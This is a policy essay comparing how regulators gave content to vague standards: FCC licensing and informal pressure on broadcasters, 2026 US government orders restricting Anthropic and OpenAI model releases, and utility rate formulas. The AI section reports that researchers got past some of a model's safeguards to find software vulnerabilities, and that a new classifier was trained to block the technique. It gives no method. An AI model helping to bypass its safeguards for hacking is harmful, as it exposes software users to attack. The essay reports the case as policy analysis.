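The preference for owners who worked at their stations lasted 28 years. Susan Bechtel applied for a new FM station in Selbyville, Delaware, but planned to hire a manager, which put her at a disadvantage. She argued that the preference was irrational, and in *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993) the appeals court in Washington agreed.

The FCC had argued, plausibly, that an owner on the premises would have a stronger incentive to run the station well, take more interest in it, and learn sooner what listeners thought. The court replied that absent owners also want their stations to succeed, and that a good manager can learn listeners' views from their letters and calls. On-site ownership did not even have to last, because a winner could sell the station after a year to someone who never visited it. Most seriously, the FCC had never checked whether stations run by their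 owners served the public better, although it had been licensing them since 1965.

The preference had also led to a good deal of pretence. Applicants presented a local person with little money as the owner who would run the station, while investors who supposedly had no say supplied the capital. Applicants can easily meet a criterion on paper if regulators can easily verify it that way.

The FCC suspended its comparative hearings and never found a replacement for the lost criterion. In 1997 Congress told it to use auctions to choose between rival applicants for most commercial stations, and the first took place in 1999. The commission must still find that licensing the winning bidder serves the public interest, but price now decides who wins. Auctions choose the winner by a rule instead of an open standard, which makes the choice fast and hard to dispute. They do not address what the winner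 should broadcast, the question that occupied the commissioners of 1929.

The FCC does not auction licenses for non-commercial educational stations. In 2000 it adopted a points system for them, which gives fixed scores for factors such as local roots and not owning other stations nearby. The system covers some of the same considerations as the 1965 criteria but sets the weights in advance, so the two commissioners in the example above would have to agree.

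### Is the phrase empty?

Many people who have studied or run the FCC have found the public interest standard vague. *Revisiting the broadcast public interest standard in communications law and regulation* (Brotman, 2017) describes decades of uncertainty about it in Congress, the courts and the commission, and finds that the FCC consistently refused to adopt concrete standards. Bill Chamberlin, a scholar of media law, wrote in 1982 of the FCC's "weak track record" in interpreting the phrase. Michael Powell, who later became chairman, joked in 1998 that he had waited up all night after his swearing-in for the angel of the public interest, but she had not come. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the commission until January 2017, called the public interest "a pretty malleable concept" and said he had looked for another standard, the common good, but he didn't explain why that would be less malleable.

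Mark Fowler, who chaired the FCC from 1981 to 1987, criticized the public interest standard but was willing to keep the phrase as long as it meant whatever audiences chose to watch and hear. The FCC came to rely more on market forces and reduced the license renewal application to something like a postcard.

Defenders think the changes show the phrase working as intended. Newton Minow, President Kennedy's FCC chairman, wrote that without a commitment to the public interest, government action on communications "would be without meaning". The Supreme Court called the standard "a supple instrument" in 1940, and in *NBC v. United States* (1943) it rejected a claim that the standard was unconstitutionally vague. If Congress had written the commission's early criteria into a more exact statute, it would have had to repeal them within a generation. In 1928 the commission disapproved of stations that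 mainly played records, and in 1929 it was wary of television in the broadcast band because hardly anyone had a set.

This defence works better for some changes than for others. New technology was a good reason to rethink records, television and scarcity. It does not explain why unsponsored programmes mattered in 1946 and stopped mattering in 1960, or why an owner's presence at the station was considered valuable for 28 years without any evidence that it was.

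Short's study is more systematic. It covers 35 railway merger decisions by the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) from 1923 to 1999, 60 merger decisions by the FCC from 1943 to 2019, and 94 by the federal energy regulator, now called FERC, from 1937 to 2020. It also covers a set of water rights decisions by California's water board. In all four settings, the public interest test decided the outcome, and the parties argued openly about what it required. Short coded how each agency defined the public interest, how much discretion it claimed, what reasons the parties and the agency gave, and which reasons the agency accepted.

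| Agency | Efficiency | Other factors or values in statute or common law | Procedure | Values outside the statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | 199 | 74 | 60 | 14 |
| FCC (mergers) | 168 | 72 | 59 | 46 |
| FERC | 266 | 193 | 68 | 6 |
| California water board | 50 | 496 | 105 | 20 |

Efficiency, which covers costs, prices, competition and service quality, made up 57 percent of all mentions of reasons at the ICC, about half at the FCC and FERC, and only 7 percent in California, where the legislature had written environmental and community values into the water code. Procedural reasons included an applicant's willingness to meet objections.

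The agencies' definitions were explicit and fairly stable, and changes usually resulted from a new statute or court ruling. The FCC claimed broad discretion in only 10 of its 60 decisions, and in 17 it acknowledged that a statute bound it. Arguments about the wider community rarely changed a result. The FCC accepted four of the 24 such arguments that merger opponents or dissenting commissioners raised.

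These results undercut the charge that officials use "public interest" as a licence to do whatever they like. They support a milder charge, that the phrase means little by itself and takes most of its content from the surrounding statute and from economics. Merger cases invite economic argument, as Short acknowledges, and an agency's published reasons may not be its real ones. Stable factors don't guarantee predictable results either, as the Riverside example shows. Most importantly for broadcasting, Short left out FCC licensing because free speech law constrains it heavily, so the study can't show whether the phrase was empty in the setting that made it notorious.

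It does suggest why merger review was steadier. Congress gave the ICC a list of factors in 1940 and added competition in 1980, but it never listed what listeners should get from a station. FERC, however, managed without much of a list from Congress. In 1966 it set out six factors, such as the effects on rates and competition, and it resisted requests to add more. It cut the list to three in 1996 and added a fourth after Congress amended the law in 2005. An agency can evidently give an open phrase a lasting meaning by itself, though this is probably easier when the factors concern prices than when they concern programmes.

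According to Brookings' *90 years later, the broadcast public interest standard remains ill-defined*, Brotman wants Congress to define the standard more clearly and the FCC to publish guidelines in the meantime. A clearer definition from Congress is a sensible idea. Guidelines have a longer history than the proposal implies, since regulators published them in 1928, 1946, 1960 and 1965. The 1965 guidelines were quite specific, and the FCC could have saved much of them by giving the factors fixed weights and checking, before 1993, whether owners who worked at their stations ran them any better.

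## Pressure without a formal decision: licences, mergers and model releases

The FCC published its 1965 criteria for choosing between applicants and explained its choices in writing, so Susan Bechtel was eventually able to persuade a court to throw out one of the criteria. Much of the commission's influence over broadcasters, however, involves no formal decision. A company needs the regulator's permission, the standard for granting it is so open that the regulator could always refuse, and every month of waiting costs money. The chairman may then be able to influence the company just by making his displeasure known.

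Suppose delay costs a merging company $30 million a month, and resisting the regulator's wishes would add eight months. Even if the company is certain to win in court, resisting would cost it $240 million that it can't recover. It is better off accepting any demand that costs less, including one the regulator has no power to impose. It can't appeal in the meantime, because the regulator hasn't made a formal decision. Accepting is even easier when somebody else, such as a scriptwriter or a comedian, bears most of the cost.

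### The family viewing hour

In 1974, congressional committees pressed the FCC to address sex and violence on television. A rule would have been legally risky, because the First Amendment protects broadcasters' speech and the Communications Act forbids censorship. The commission's chairman, Richard Wiley, instead met privately with executives of the three big networks and the National Association of Broadcasters between October 1974 and April 1975. According to LexPlug's *Writers Guild of America v. American Broadcasting*, he urged them to adopt something like a "family viewing hour" and warned that formal action might follow if they failed to regulate themselves.

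CBS proposed an amendment to the association's television code, ABC and NBC quickly announced similar policies, and the association adopted the amendment in April 1975. It barred programmes unsuitable for a family audience from the first hour of the networks' evening schedule and the hour before it. CBS moved *All in the Family*, a comedy about a bigoted dock foreman, from eight o'clock on Saturdays to nine on Mondays.

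The writers' union sued, and so did Tandem Productions, which made the comedy. In *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (1976), a federal district court in California ruled that Wiley's campaign had violated the First Amendment. The judge accepted that networks could clean up their own schedules, but found that these networks had given in to government pressure. The networks, which were defendants alongside the FCC, defended the policy as their own.

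The Ninth Circuit (1979), the federal appeals court for the western states, set the judgment aside because the trial judge should have let the FCC consider the complaint first. The FCC therefore had to rule on the conduct of Wiley, its own former chairman, and cleared him in 1983. The association had dropped its code by then, and no surviving court judgment settled whether he had coerced anyone.

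The line between persuasion and coercion is hard to draw, and Wiley had a reasonable defence. Officials are allowed to have opinions, many parents shared his, and the networks could have said no. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York financial regulator who allegedly pressured insurers to drop the National Rifle Association, the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticise speech but may not use their power to coerce companies into punishing it. Courts consider the official's tone, the official's authority over the company, any mention of consequences, and whether the company took the words as a threat. The ruling helps people who can prove what an official said, which is difficult if the conversation was private.

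### Mergers

The FCC can stop a merger without ever issuing a final refusal. A company that buys a broadcaster needs the FCC's approval to take over the broadcaster's licences, and the applicants must prove that the transfer serves the public interest. The commission aims to decide within 180 days but can pause the count. If the applicants don't persuade it, it sends the case to a hearing, and companies usually give up at that point. Sinclair and Tribune, two owners of television stations, did so in 2018.

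Applicants have learned to offer "voluntary commitments" to win approval. In December 2006, the FCC let AT&T buy BellSouth after AT&T promised, among other things, to treat all internet traffic alike for two years. The FCC had not managed to write such a rule for the whole industry, but two Democratic commissioners obtained the promise because AT&T needed their votes to break a deadlock. Many people liked the result. Commissioners of both parties have used mergers this way, and the practice was well established before Brendan Carr became chairman in January 2025.

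### The FCC under Carr

Carr relied heavily on the FCC's policy against news distortion. Since 1969 the commission has held that a station that deliberately falsifies the news fails to serve the public interest. A complainant needs outside evidence of intent, such as a memo or an employee's testimony, and the commission has rarely found a violation. Days before Carr took over, his predecessor dismissed complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations and a petition against a Fox station. Carr revived the complaints but not the Fox petition.

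The CBS complaint concerned the editing of a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris, over which Donald Trump was also suing the network. CBS's owner, Paramount, was waiting for the FCC to approve its $8 billion merger with Skydance, a film company. In early July 2025 Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle the President's lawsuit. On 24 July the FCC approved the merger by a vote of two to one. Skydance had promised in writing to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to look into complaints of bias at CBS, and to have no diversity programmes.

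Carr welcomed the commitments, arguing that Americans no longer trusted the national news media, and denied that the lawsuit had anything to do with the review. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, accused the FCC of pressing Paramount into the settlement and of imposing controls on a newsroom. No public document proves that the FCC pressed Paramount to settle, but the charge about newsroom controls rests on commitments in the commission's own order. Paramount and Skydance had little basis to appeal, since they had received the approval they asked for.

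Carr's remarks about Jimmy Kimmel came closer to an open threat. On 17 September 2025, two days after Kimmel spoke on his ABC show about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Carr told a podcast host that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way." He said companies could act on Kimmel or the FCC would have more work to do. Within hours, Nexstar announced that it would drop the show, and ABC suspended it. Nexstar owned many ABC affiliates and needed the FCC's permission to buy its rival Tegna. Kimmel was back on 23 September. Carr said afterwards that he had not threatened anyone's licence and that Disney, ABC's owner, and the local stations had made business decisions. Even Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who chairs the committee that oversees the FCC, compared the remark to a mobster's.

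Carr's justification is a serious one. Broadcasters, unlike cable channels and podcasters, use public airwaves for free, and in return the law requires them to serve the public interest. He argues that the FCC had stopped enforcing this requirement and that local stations should feel free to reject national networks' programmes. The commissioners of 1946 asked much more of broadcasters' schedules than he has, but they published their expectations and addressed them to every station. Carr's interventions have mostly followed the President's complaints about particular programmes, and his treatment of the Fox petition makes it hard to see a neutral policy behind them. In November 2025 former FCC chairs and commissioners from both parties asked the commission to repeal the news distortion policy, and he refused.

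In 2026 the pressure spread to new subjects. In January the FCC's staff warned that talk shows might not be exempt from the rule that gives rival election candidates equal time. In February CBS's lawyers cautioned *The Late Show* about an interview with James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, although the FCC had not ruled on the show. The host, Stephen Colbert, put the interview on YouTube instead. In March, amid complaints about coverage of the war with Iran, Carr told broadcasters that they had a chance to correct course before their licence renewals. In April the FCC ordered Disney to apply years early to renew the licences of ABC's own stations. It cited an inquiry into Disney's diversity practices, but the order came a day after the President and his wife had demanded that ABC dismiss Kimmel over a joke. A renewal case may take years, but it can at least end in a ruling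 that a court can review.

### The order to Anthropic

American AI developers have no licence that officials could threaten to withdraw, and the executive order of 2 June 2026 on testing frontier models cannot be used to create one. Even this mild order nearly failed. President Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft about three hours before the ceremony (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). His former AI adviser, David Sacks, had called that morning, reportedly to warn that voluntary review could harden into licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that without a settled process, companies would deal with the government through back channels and the White House would overreact to the first serious scare.

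The scare came ten days after the President signed the order. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for selected partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. On 12 June at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from letting any foreign national, anywhere, use either model without a licence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched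 both models off for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters to firms selling chip equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter, a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation on exports that foreign military intelligence might use. The department was applying both in a new way. It had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and since 2009 it had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export.

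The published statements show how the test changed over the following weeks, and how little of one OpenAI ever received.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who acted | Legal authority cited | Stated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 needs a licence | Lutnick, by letter | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
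| 26 June | Some US organisations may use Mythos 5 again | Lutnick, by letter | Exemption from the same requirement | "Appropriate safeguards" for trusted partners |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group | Two White House offices asked; OpenAI agreed | None | None published |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | Lutnick, by letter | Withdrawal of the same requirement | Anthropic's commitments on security |
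| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | OpenAI, after talks with officials | None | None published |

The first test concerns who might obtain the models, the second concerns safeguards, and the third concerns the company's future behaviour. Anthropic undertook to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick also wrote on social media that the government had worked to ensure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)). He reserved the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but set no criteria for judging either and promised no notice or hearing. In September he explained the company's return to favour: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)).

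Lutnick signed the letters, but he may not have made the decision. Transformer describes Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick competing to influence the President. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what test he had applied, whether other models had the same abilities and who in the administration could restore access. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the department's under-secretary for export controls, answered questions at a later House hearing about the reasons for the first letter, but would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report about Amazon's chief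 executive, Andy Jassy.

The technical case for the order looks weak on the published evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) notes that models with the same ability had been on sale since October 2025. But officials had some reason to worry. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept Fable's users from using those abilities. When one safeguard fails, officials can't know within hours whether the others will hold.

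Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. As in broadcasting, some of the burden fell on people outside the negotiation.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved partners, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). They had no statute behind the request and apparently didn't need one, because Anthropic's two newest models had been offline for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group "at their request" and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the company had made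 "many changes" during talks with Lutnick, Bessent and others, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official was legally correct, so there was no formal decision to examine, even though officials had asked for the delay, tested the model and discussed changes to it.

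*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. OpenAI's behaviour supports this, though a company planning to list its shares may have wanted good relations with the government anyway. The article also notes that officials could secretly name one political party a "trusted partner" with early access to a model before an election and leave out the other. It cites no evidence that they have done this, but outsiders would struggle to find out under an unpublished framework.

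### What broadcasters and AI developers have in common

In each field, officials controlled something the companies badly needed, and the companies made promises that no general rule required. Neither Skydance nor Anthropic gave up anything it valued more than a quick approval. Their competitors had no published standard to read, so they learned what officials wanted by watching.

The demands concern quite different subjects. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a broadcaster for its opinions, so when Carr comments on a comedian's monologue, the demand itself is suspect. Asking a company to fix a security hole is ordinary government business, so the main objections are to the method and the evidence. The distinction could blur, because officials who can delay a model over its safeguards could also delay it over its answers to political questions. The President has already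 issued an order against "woke AI". Anthropic's history with the administration also raises suspicion, since the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models.

The FCC always has something to withhold, because broadcasting licences expire and mergers need approval. Officials had no equivalent over AI models until Lutnick improvised one from export law. The first intervention was therefore more formal than anything Carr did to ABC in September 2025, since Anthropic at least received a written order with legal citations. The second was less formal than a merger review. Delay also does more harm in AI, where a rival may release a better model within weeks, so a smaller threat may be enough to pressure a company.

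The Kimmel case was also more public than the OpenAI case. Carr made his remark about Kimmel on a podcast, and viewers, performers and senators objected within hours. Officials dealt with OpenAI in private, and the public learned of the request because journalists and the company disclosed it.

### Was there any other quick tool?

Wiley used informal pressure to get around a legal limit, since the FCC probably couldn't have imposed a family hour by rule. Lutnick has a better defence, because no federal statute allowed an official to halt the release of a dangerous model, and the Commerce Department's testing centre could only advise. A new regulation would have taken months. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* concludes that the department may have to rely on private, one-off directives unless the government is willing to consider broader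 safety rules. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process.

The need for speed is a good argument for the order in its first few days. If a method of turning a widely available model into a hacking tool had been spreading, waiting for a complete technical review would have been reckless. But a telephone call would have been faster, and the House members asked Lutnick whether anyone had asked Anthropic to pause before he sent the letter. OpenAI complied with a request, but under pressure from the order Lutnick had just issued, so its compliance doesn't prove that asking Anthropic would have worked on 12 June.

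The argument stopped applying well before 30 June. By then officials had spent 18 days with Anthropic, and the centre's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and, by the company's account, found both "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick had time to write down what would trigger another order. Anthropic was already proposing to score each bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. By the company's own tests, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion. A regulated company shouldn't write its regulator's test alone, but officials could have adopted, changed or rejected Anthropic's proposal in public. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for, and kept it secret.

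## How "just and reasonable" became a calculation: utility rates

American utility regulators started with an instruction about as vague as the FCC's. Congress required railway charges to be "reasonable and just" from 1887 and interstate gas prices to be "just and reasonable" from 1938, but neither law explained how to judge whether a price met the standard. Over roughly seventy years, commissions and courts turned the phrase into a calculation that a company, a city and a judge could all check. Regulators still had to use judgement, and utilities learned to exploit the calculation, but most disputes were about a few numbers.

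### The search for fair value

The U.S. Supreme Court had left the level of prices to legislatures in *Munn v. Illinois*, but by the 1890s it was willing to review those prices. Nebraska passed a law in 1893 that cut railway rates for freight moving within the state by an average of 29.5 percent, and shareholders sued. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Court went through the accounts of seven railways. In the year to June 1891, the Burlington line spent $66.24 to earn each $100 in Nebraska, and the Court accepted an estimate that local freight cost at least $10 more. Under the new law, the company would have received $70.50 for freight that cost $76.24 to carry. Most of the other lines would have lost money too, so the Court blocked the law.

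Those losses were enough to decide the case, but the Court also set out a general method. A railway could claim a fair return on the "fair value" of the property it used for the public. To find that value, judges should consider what the line had cost to build and improve, the market value of its stocks and bonds, what it would cost to build now, its operating expenses, and what it would probably earn under the disputed rates. The Court did not say how to weigh these items, and it predicted that fair compensation would "always be an embarrassing question".

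The last item made the method circular. Suppose a railway earns $10 million a year after expenses, and investors expect 8 percent from businesses like it, so they will pay $125 million for the railway. A fair return of 8 percent on $125 million is $10 million, so the rates count as fair. Now the legislature cuts the rates until the railway earns $6 million. Investors will pay only $75 million, 8 percent of that is $6 million, and the new rates also count as fair. Any rate passes the test, because the value depends on the rate. Using the market prices of the railway's stocks and bonds to set its value has the same defect.

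The cost of rebuilding the line doesn't depend on rates, but estimating it meant guessing about a project nobody intended to carry out. Companies favoured this measure when prices had risen since they built, and customers did when prices had fallen. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fair Return on Fair Value*, the Court kept supervising the details of rate-making until 1944.

### The formula

The arithmetic itself is simple. A utility's permitted revenue is

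revenue = operating costs + (rate of return × rate base).

The rate base is the value of the plant the company uses to serve the public, such as pipes, power lines and buildings, after subtracting wear. The return covers interest on the company's debts and profit for its shareholders. A utility with operating costs of $400 million, a rate base of $2 billion and an allowed return of 8 percent may collect $560 million a year, which is its operating costs plus a $160 million return. If it sells 5 billion kilowatt-hours, customers pay an average of 11.2 cents each.

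Both sides can see how much money is at stake in each disagreement. Each year, an extra percentage point of return costs this utility's customers $20 million, and valuing the plant at $3 billion instead of $2 billion costs them $80 million.

### Judging the result

The case that freed regulators from fair value began in July 1938, when Cleveland and Akron complained to the Federal Power Commission about the price of West Virginia gas. The seller, Hope Natural Gas, belonged to Standard Oil of New Jersey. The company and the commission used very different numbers in the formula.

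| | Company | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Rate base | $66 million | $33.7 million |
| Rate of return | 8% | 6.5% |
| Permitted return per year | $5.28 million | $2.19 million |

The rate base accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. The commission started from the plant's actual cost of $52 million, subtracted $22.3 million for wear and used-up gas, and added about $4.1 million for working capital, planned additions and undeveloped land. Hope started from an estimated $97 million cost of rebuilding everything, which the commission called "too conjectural and illusory" to count. Because Hope was earning at least $5.8 million a year, the commission ordered it in 1942 to cut its charges by $3.6 million.

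In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court restored a rate order that an appeals court had thrown out because the commission had ignored present fair value. The Court reasoned that fair value is the end product of rate-making and can't be its starting point. Congress had provided no formula, so the commission could choose its own, and a court should look at "the result reached not the method employed". The return had to be similar to what investors could earn in businesses with similar risks, and large enough for the company to keep its credit and attract capital. Anyone challenging the rates had to show convincingly that the rates' consequences were unreasonable.

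Justice Jackson, writing separately, objected that he had no instinct for telling a reasonable price from an unreasonable one. His objection was fair, since "judge the result" could be as empty as "public interest", but the facts of the case gave the test some content. Hope had paid more than $97 million in dividends over four decades and had earned back its owners' investment nearly seven times. If its plant had really been worth $66 million, it would have earned only 3.27 percent a year between 1937 and 1940. A company earning that little would have asked for higher rates, but Hope never did in that time, and it kept its property in good order.

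West Virginia wanted the commission to also consider that a higher gas price would support the state's tax revenue, conserve a dwindling resource and protect the state's coal industry. The Court concluded from the history of the Natural Gas Act that Congress had mainly wanted to protect consumers from exploitation, so these benefits could not justify a higher rate. It reasoned similarly in *NAACP v. FPC* in 1976, when it refused to read "public interest" as an order to police discrimination in hiring. The formula stayed manageable partly because the Act's purpose was clear enough for judges to rule out some considerations.

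### The zone of reasonableness

The commission could calculate costs for Hope because Hope was one company with one set of books. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1954, it also had to regulate 3,372 independent gas producers. By 1960 it estimated that even with three times the staff it would not clear its backlog until 2043. It gave up setting rates company by company and set maximum prices for whole producing regions, starting with the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico.

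The hearings had 384 parties, lasted almost two years and filled more than 30,000 pages. For newly committed gas, the producers asked for 23.24 cents per thousand cubic feet and the distributors who bought it proposed 15.39 cents. In Texas, the commission allowed 16.5 cents for new gas and 14.5 cents for gas that was already flowing. It reasoned that a higher price would encourage companies to look for new gas, but that old gas would mostly keep flowing without one.

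In the *Permian Basin Area Rate Cases* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the scheme and held that courts could not set aside any rate within a "zone of reasonableness". Prices below the zone are too low to attract capital, and prices above it exploit customers. Evidence and opposing experts can narrow the zone, but the commission still has to choose a rate within it, which is a policy decision. The two prices for Texas gas relied on a prediction about how drillers would respond. Interstate gas ran short in the 1970s, and many economists blamed price ceilings like these.

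### How companies exploit the formula

A utility earns a return on its plant but not on wages, fuel or outside contracts. If it raises capital at 6 percent a year and the regulator allows a return of 8 percent, each extra $100 million of plant brings shareholders $2 million a year. Suppose a town needs more power on hot afternoons. The company could pay factories $4 million a year to use less at those times, or it could build a $100 million substation, whose allowed return alone would cost customers $8 million a year. Customers would prefer the contract, but shareholders would gain nothing from it.

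Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, developed a theory of firms whose permitted profit rises with their investment in plant, and applied it to American telephone and telegraph companies. They found that such a firm does not produce its output at the lowest cost. It may also expand into a second regulated market at a loss, because the new plant raises its total permitted profit and it can cover the loss by charging more in its original market. Competitors with lower costs may then have to leave the second market.

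The obvious cure is to set the allowed return equal to the cost of capital, which is hard for a regulator to do. The interest on a utility's debt is on record, but the return that shareholders require is not. Many regulators use the capital asset pricing model, which starts with the interest rate on safe government bonds and adds a premium for risk:

required return = safe rate + beta × market premium.

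Beta measures how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market, and the market premium is the extra return investors expect from shares in general. Suppose the safe rate is 4 percent. Using the same respected formula, a consumer group that argues for a beta of 0.6 and a premium of 5 points gets a return of 7 percent, while a utility that argues for 0.9 and 7 points gets 10.3 percent. If shareholders fund half of a $2 billion rate base, the difference is $33 million a year.

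### How large are the excess returns?

Two large studies suggest that utilities have been winning this argument. *Regulated equity returns* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019) examined 1,596 American electricity rate cases from 1980 to 2018. In 1980 regulators allowed shareholders an average return 2.77 percentage points above the interest rate on ten-year government bonds. By 2018 the margin was 6.68 points.

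Greater risk would have justified a wider margin, but by these measures utilities became safer. They relied less on debt, their assets' betas fell, and the market premium declined. Regulators who followed the capital asset pricing model, as many claimed to, should have narrowed the margin. Rode and Fischbeck suspect that regulators were attached to round numbers, because decisions between 2010 and 2015 bunched just above 10 percent. They doubt that the industry had captured its regulators, partly because regulators granted a fairly steady share of what utilities asked for. That is weak evidence against capture, since the share would also be steady if utilities always asked for too much and regulators cut each request by about the same proportion.

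The margin over government bonds does not by itself measure the excess, because shareholders deserve some return for taking risks. In *Rate of return regulation revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026) estimated the excess directly for electricity and gas, and put its cost to American consumers at an average of $7 billion a year. Their 2025 working paper gives a range of $3 billion to $11 billion, depending on the assumptions. The central estimate puts shareholders' allowed returns 2 to 5 percentage points too high over three decades. Assumptions more favourable to utilities reduce this to between half a point and 2 points, but they also imply that returns in the 1980s and 1990s were far too low, which is hard to believe because companies kept investing throughout.

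The study also found that utilities time their rate cases to their advantage. They can request a new case when their costs rise and wait when their costs fall, so allowed returns rise quickly when interest rates go up and fall slowly when they come down. Each extra year between cases is associated with a gap about 0.14 points wider.

Averch and Johnson's effect also appears in the data. The published paper links a return one percentage point higher with 2 to 4 percent more capital. But most of the $7 billion is customers' overpayment for plant that utilities would have built anyway, and only a modest part comes from extra building.

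The industry replies that low returns are a false economy. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure argues that weaker credit raises the cost of financing and can slow investment in the grid while data centres are adding to demand. The risk is real, and no study can observe the true cost of equity. However, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that British regulators allowed returns up to 4 percentage points lower and British utilities still attracted enough investment. The two countries' investors and utilities differ, so American regulators shouldn't just copy the British figure, but the comparison casts doubt on whether American utilities need all of their higher return.

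The calculation did have one large advantage over the FCC's licensing criteria, because researchers could compare thousands of decisions with a benchmark and estimate the cost of the errors in dollars. Nobody can say how much listeners lost, financially or otherwise, because the FCC spent 28 years preferring owners who worked at their stations.

### A ranked objective in Britain

British legislators also tried to constrain their energy regulator by ranking its aims. The Electricity Act 1989, under which the government privatised the industry, put meeting demand, keeping companies financially sound and promoting competition ahead of protecting consumers. The Utilities Act 2000 reversed the order by making the protection of consumers' interests the principal objective of the regulator, Ofgem, wherever appropriate by promoting competition. Ofgem also had to consider whether companies could finance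 their work, and the needs of disabled, elderly, rural and low-income customers.

Parliament kept adding to the principal objective. The Energy Act 2008 extended it to future consumers as well as existing ones, and the Energy Act 2010 specified that their interests included lower greenhouse gas emissions and secure supplies. The Energy Act 2023 added the government's legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. In 2024 ministers extended to Ofgem a separate duty to consider economic growth.

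Each addition is reasonable, but together they undo much of the ranking. Suppose Ofgem has to decide whether to let a company build a £1 billion power line to connect wind farms. Existing consumers would soon start paying for it, and future consumers would get cleaner power. Both effects now count as consumers' interests, so the conflict falls within the objective that was supposed to settle it.

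Committees in both houses of Parliament criticised the results. In a 2022 report on Ofgem and net zero, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee wanted the climate target included in Ofgem's duties, but it also wanted ministers to give clearer guidance on the trade-offs. In 2024 the same committee found that regulators in many sectors had accumulated duties without enough direction about which came first. These positions are hard to reconcile, and they show how lists of duties grow, because people who want fewer duties often want to add one of their own.

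From the summer of 2021, as wholesale gas prices soared, 29 energy suppliers collapsed, at a cost of about £94 per household. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded in 2022 that Ofgem had not struck the right balance between promoting competition and making sure that suppliers were financially resilient. The 2000 Act had ranked Ofgem's aims and named competition as a way of protecting consumers, but Ofgem still overvalued competition. It let weakly funded companies into the market to get more of it, and consumers paid when those companies failed.

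### What AI oversight is missing

Rate-setters could turn "just and reasonable" into a calculation because they had a quantity to measure. Lawyers can argue about which costs belong in a rate base, but those costs are dollars that a company spent and recorded. AI regulators have no agreed unit for a model's danger. California's SB 53 defines how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but regulators would also need to know how likely such an event is, and they can't get that figure from a company's accounts.

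*Hope* suggests that regulators can manage without a perfect measure. The commission used a cost it could verify, without finding the true value of Hope's wells, and the Court checked the outcome against facts such as dividends and credit. An AI oversight body could likewise start from things that testers can observe, as in Anthropic's proposal to score bypasses of a model's safeguards. Such scores would track risk only loosely, and companies would respond to them. A utility that earns money on its plant builds more of it, and a developer that got credit for spending on safety tests would presumably buy a lot of expensive ones.

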